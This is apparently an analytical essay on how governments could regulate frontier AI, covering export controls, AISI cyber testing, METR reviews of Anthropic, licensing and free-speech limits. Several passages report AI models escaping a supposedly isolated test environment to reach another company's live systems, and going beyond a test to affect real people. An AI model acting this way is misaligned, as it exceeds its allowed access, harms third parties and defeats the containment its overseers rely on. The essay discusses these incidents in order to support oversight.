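Hardware controls do little about a model whose parameters are already public. Barnett puts the parameters of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and a few chips can run a copy. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. In *How Export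 Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still help after developers lose control of a model, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability also falls each year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 according to estimates Barnett cites. Today 100,000 chips might take about a month to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the requirement fell threefold a year, then three years later a lab could reach the same ability in a month with about 3,700 of those chips. If it fell sixtyfold a year, a single chip could in theory do the work in two weeks.

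The higher estimate may be far too high, but even the lower one would force officials to keep lowering their thresholds, which would bring more small developers under the rules. Labs that want the best model will still need enormous data centres, because the cost of staying at the frontier grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Control over hardware therefore gives a government leverage over the newest models, but it can delay the spread of older ones by only a few years.

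Labs can also use a dangerous model without releasing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall than anything the company sold. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment it thought was isolated, exploited an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that rules about public release do not cover this kind of failure. Officials who monitored a data centre might notice internal use, but Barnett says the tools for telling training from ordinary use are still at an early stage.

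### What public testers can do

Britain has shown that a government can employ people who test frontier models well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no way in left on purpose. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), building it took five months and involved a specialist security firm.

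The results appeared on 1 December 2026, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

| OpenAI model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Still, the test distinguished the new models from an older one and supported OpenAI's view that both new models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", so public testers may struggle to build hard tests as fast as the labs build models.

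AISI depended on OpenAI for access. It tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published its results about two weeks after the launch. The institute has no power to demand a model or delay a release.

Government testing can also cause harm. In August AISI reported on an earlier test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default. A regulator that tested every frontier model would need to contain them at least as well as a lab does.

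Frontier labs have far more money and staff than AISI. Britain gave the institute's predecessor £100 million to start work in 2023. Anthropic raised $65 billion, roughly 500 times as much, in one funding round in May 2026. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, when OpenAI employed several thousand people. A tester does not need to match a lab's budget, just as the FDA does not need to match a drug company's, but it must be able to hire people the labs also want.

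Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said in June that the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts" before it began to restrict models, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). He overstated this, since the Commerce Department's testers examined Kimi K3 and Anthropic's safeguards within weeks. But testers can't set the policy on which test results should stop a release.

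### What outsiders cannot see

The evaluation group METR has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders, but its reviews show that much remains hidden. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

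For this October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. From mid-October, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

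METR could publish that conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but not much of the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers.

A government could avoid this problem with a legal right to see such evidence and a duty to keep it secret. The FDA already reviews drug companies' trade secrets on those terms. Access would still leave some questions open, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material.

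### Whether a lab would move abroad

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. He had threatened to give up a market, which is much easier than moving the staff and data centres needed to develop a model.

A lab that moved abroad would still be bound by a rule covering every model sold in the country, unless it also gave up its customers there. It would also need chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that the United States and its allies would have little reason to export the best ones to a "compute haven" whose lax rules threatened their own security and competitiveness. The labs' investors, cloud partners and largest customers are mostly American.

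Governments approve chip exports for reasons other than leverage over labs. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, with security conditions. If such sales grow, a lab could do more of its training in the Gulf. The US government could block further sales, but recovering the chips already there would be harder.

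Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, with an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. No federal safety requirement on the labs' models in that period could explain the drop, so immigration policy or better jobs elsewhere may matter more to researchers than safety rules do.

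A lab's threat to leave is weak against the United States as long as the country controls the chips and the market that labs need. The threat is stronger against a country such as Britain, which a lab could stop serving without losing much.

### The argument that rules would help China

Opponents of safety rules also argue that China would overtake American labs while the labs waited for approval. That is more likely if China is close behind, and Woodward and Rogoyski write that the gap narrowed significantly over the past year. A large American lead might also matter for safety, because a government that trusts its own labs more than China's would want its own to reach dangerous capabilities first.

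How much of its lead a lab loses to a rule depends on which activity the rule delays. Suppose an American lab is eight months ahead of a Chinese rival and releases three models a year. Officials review each finished model for 45 days, the minimum notice in Warner's September bill. If the lab keeps training its next model during the review, each release comes 45 days later, and its lead in released models falls to about six and a half months and stays there. If it had to stop all training during each review, it would lose four and a half months a year, and its lead would disappear in less than two years.

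China's labs have narrowed the gap even though they must register chatbots before offering them to the public, so a government can require approval before release without destroying its industry. But the registration tests mostly concern political content, and a demanding safety test could burden labs more.

A long halt to training is a harder case, because a country that stopped alone could fall behind. Barnett concludes that a halt would have to be international and verifiable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust, but Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the equivalent for AI today. Chips would probably be the best thing to inspect. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could be confident that no secret, dangerous development was under way if they knew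 where nearly all AI chips were and could verify that those chips were being used for something else. It also warns that developers may come to use other kinds of hardware.

### Money, voters and the 2026 midterms

AI companies have quickly increased their political spending. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, and Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying across all subjects. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry funds both sides, but judging by these two sums, opponents of strict rules started with far more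 money.

Barnett expects AI companies to use their growing wealth, and perhaps their own models, to campaign against restraint. Barnett mentions one company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. People may also come to depend on AI at work and at home, which would make strict limits less popular.

For now, American opinion favours regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg centre found that opposition to local data centres had risen by 12 points in four months, in both parties. This gives local officials a reason to refuse building permits, which could slow a lab down, but officials are more likely to ask for lower electricity bills than for better safeguards.

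Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Voters had many other concerns, so the result doesn't clearly show that they want AI regulated. The new majority can choose which bills reach a vote, and its committees can demand documents from labs without a new law. But President Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

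AI companies fear the government despite their influence. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, an adviser to major labs told Politico that companies seemed to be "walking on eggshells", PYMNTS reported. Company representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers because it might respond with export controls. An official at a trade group representing some leading AI companies called for a formal process.

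### What US agencies can do without a new law

Federal officials already have several powers over frontier labs, but most of them serve other purposes:

| Existing power | What officials can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence to supply chips or models to foreigners | No court has decided whether online use of a model is an export |
| Defense Production Act | Demand information from labs, as Biden's order did | A report doesn't make a model safer |
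| Consumer protection law | Sue a lab for misleading customers about safety | Officials usually act after the fact |
| Government contracts | Set conditions for the models that agencies buy | A lab can turn down the contract |
| Testing agreements | Examine models before release | Labs take part voluntarily |

None of these clearly lets an agency require every frontier model to pass a safety test before Americans can use it. An agency could try to stretch an older law to require this, but recent Supreme Court decisions make that risky. In 2022 the court said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to settle a question of vast economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of the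 court's rulings has left the government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

Congress can remove most of these doubts by giving an agency explicit authority. It can't do so for the constitutional protection of speech.

### Whether publishing a model is speech

A model's parameters are billions or trillions of numbers. Developers might argue, as Bernstein did over encryption code, that publishing them is speech and that a licence requirement is a prior restraint. Researchers study published parameters and use them to explain their work to one another. The government could reply that nobody can read a model the way a programmer reads source code, and that people download it mainly to run it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

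In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court to uphold a ban, and carry the burden of proof there. In drug regulation, the company carries that burden and can wait years for a decision from the FDA, which is what makes the regulation effective. If courts treated publishing a model's parameters like showing a film, the government might have to prove within weeks that the model was dangerous.

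The problem is smaller for a lab that keeps its parameters secret and sells access, because a rule on testing or security would govern how the lab runs a service and would not make it seek permission to publish. Duties to disclose information can raise a different objection, since the First Amendment also limits forced speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech.

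### Theories of who holds the power

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in 2023 that AI was helping to create a "technopolar" order, in which technology companies have powers that once belonged to states. A French government commission wrote the next year that in AI "public power appears largely outmatched". Labs do decide which models to build and how much outsiders learn about them, and governments increasingly need those models for their own work.

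Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states use economic networks, start from the same concentration of private power but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if much of the world depends on a few companies, a state with authority over those companies can cut off its rivals (the "chokepoint effect") and monitor what passes through them (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples were internet infrastructure and the messaging system between banks. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI and treat the June 2026 order as an example of the chokepoint effect.

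Anthropic's quick compliance with that order supports Farrell and Newman's argument, at least in the United States. But a government such as France's or Kenya's is subject to the decisions of both the company and the US government, and has little control over either.

A state can also weaken a chokepoint by using it. The United States could once deny its satellite navigation system, GPS, to anyone else, and Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars building or reviving their own. If the United States cuts off foreign users of AI too often, it could similarly encourage rivals to develop models that it can't control.

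In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, Srivastava and Bullock (2024) expect companies to both cooperate and compete with states rather than replace them. The European Union, for example, regulates large platforms through the Digital Services Act but relies on the platforms to do much of the work.

That dependence may help explain why governments often choose not to use the power they have. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a state wants private experts to be both skilled and obedient, but strict control drives away or hampers the expertise it needs. According to them, fast technological change pushes governments towards light rules, while intense rivalry with other states pushes them to develop the technology themselves. When both pressures are strong, governments turn to strict rules with monitoring and penalties.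 Johansen and Kruck found that American policy on autonomous weapons had moved from joint development to light rules, then to in-house development, and then to strict rules.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic only partly fits the trade-off. The department insisted on control and lost access to Claude, but it soon had a contract with OpenAI. Competition between labs can therefore reduce what a government loses by insisting on control. The theory is also about whether a state gets the military technology it wants and keeps it from being misused or reaching rivals. A government could achieve all of that with a lab and still do nothing to make the lab's models safer for the public.

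### Proposals for licences

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability and be able to withdraw a licence. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have required developers to put their most advanced models through an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It is close to a licence for release. Other proposals would place controls earlier or later:

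| What needs permission | What the government would need |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Agreed tests, a pass mark, skilled staff and a deadline |
| Training a model above a set size | A record of large chip clusters, monitored data centres and thresholds that officials can lower |
| Using a model inside the lab | Regular access to the lab, and a duty to report new capabilities before wide internal use |
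| Publishing parameters | A fast decision, court review and some agreement with other countries |

A licence for release most resembles the FDA's system, but officials would first have to decide what a lab must prove. A drug trial can count how many patients recover, whereas Barnett writes that AI benchmarks often miss important abilities and that it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Zero Energy could show that GPT-6.2 Astra was able to break into a well-defended network, but not how much damage criminals would do with the public version, which had its safeguards on.

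A training licence would have to be based on how much computing a lab plans to use, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. Barnett describes a strict version, in which governments ban training above a threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Barnett prefers this to controlling finished models because there is no reliable way to prove that a lab has deleted every copy. Setting the threshold too low would do a lot of harm, because it would also stop useful models that posed little danger.

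*Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes combining national regulators with an international agency and a treaty, both modelled on nuclear institutions. Countries without effective rules might find it harder to import chips, which would discourage them from becoming regulatory havens. The author acknowledges that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent this.

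Controls on internal use would require people inside the labs. Barnett suggests resident inspectors like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at power plants. METR's six staff at Anthropic have some of the same access, but Anthropic invited them, and they can't order it to stop anything.

Any licensing body would also have to convince labs that it treated them equally. Congress might once have protected the body's members from dismissal by the president, but PYMNTS reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court backed Trump's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. A lab that had quarrelled with the White House would therefore have to rely mainly on published criteria and the right to appeal to a court.
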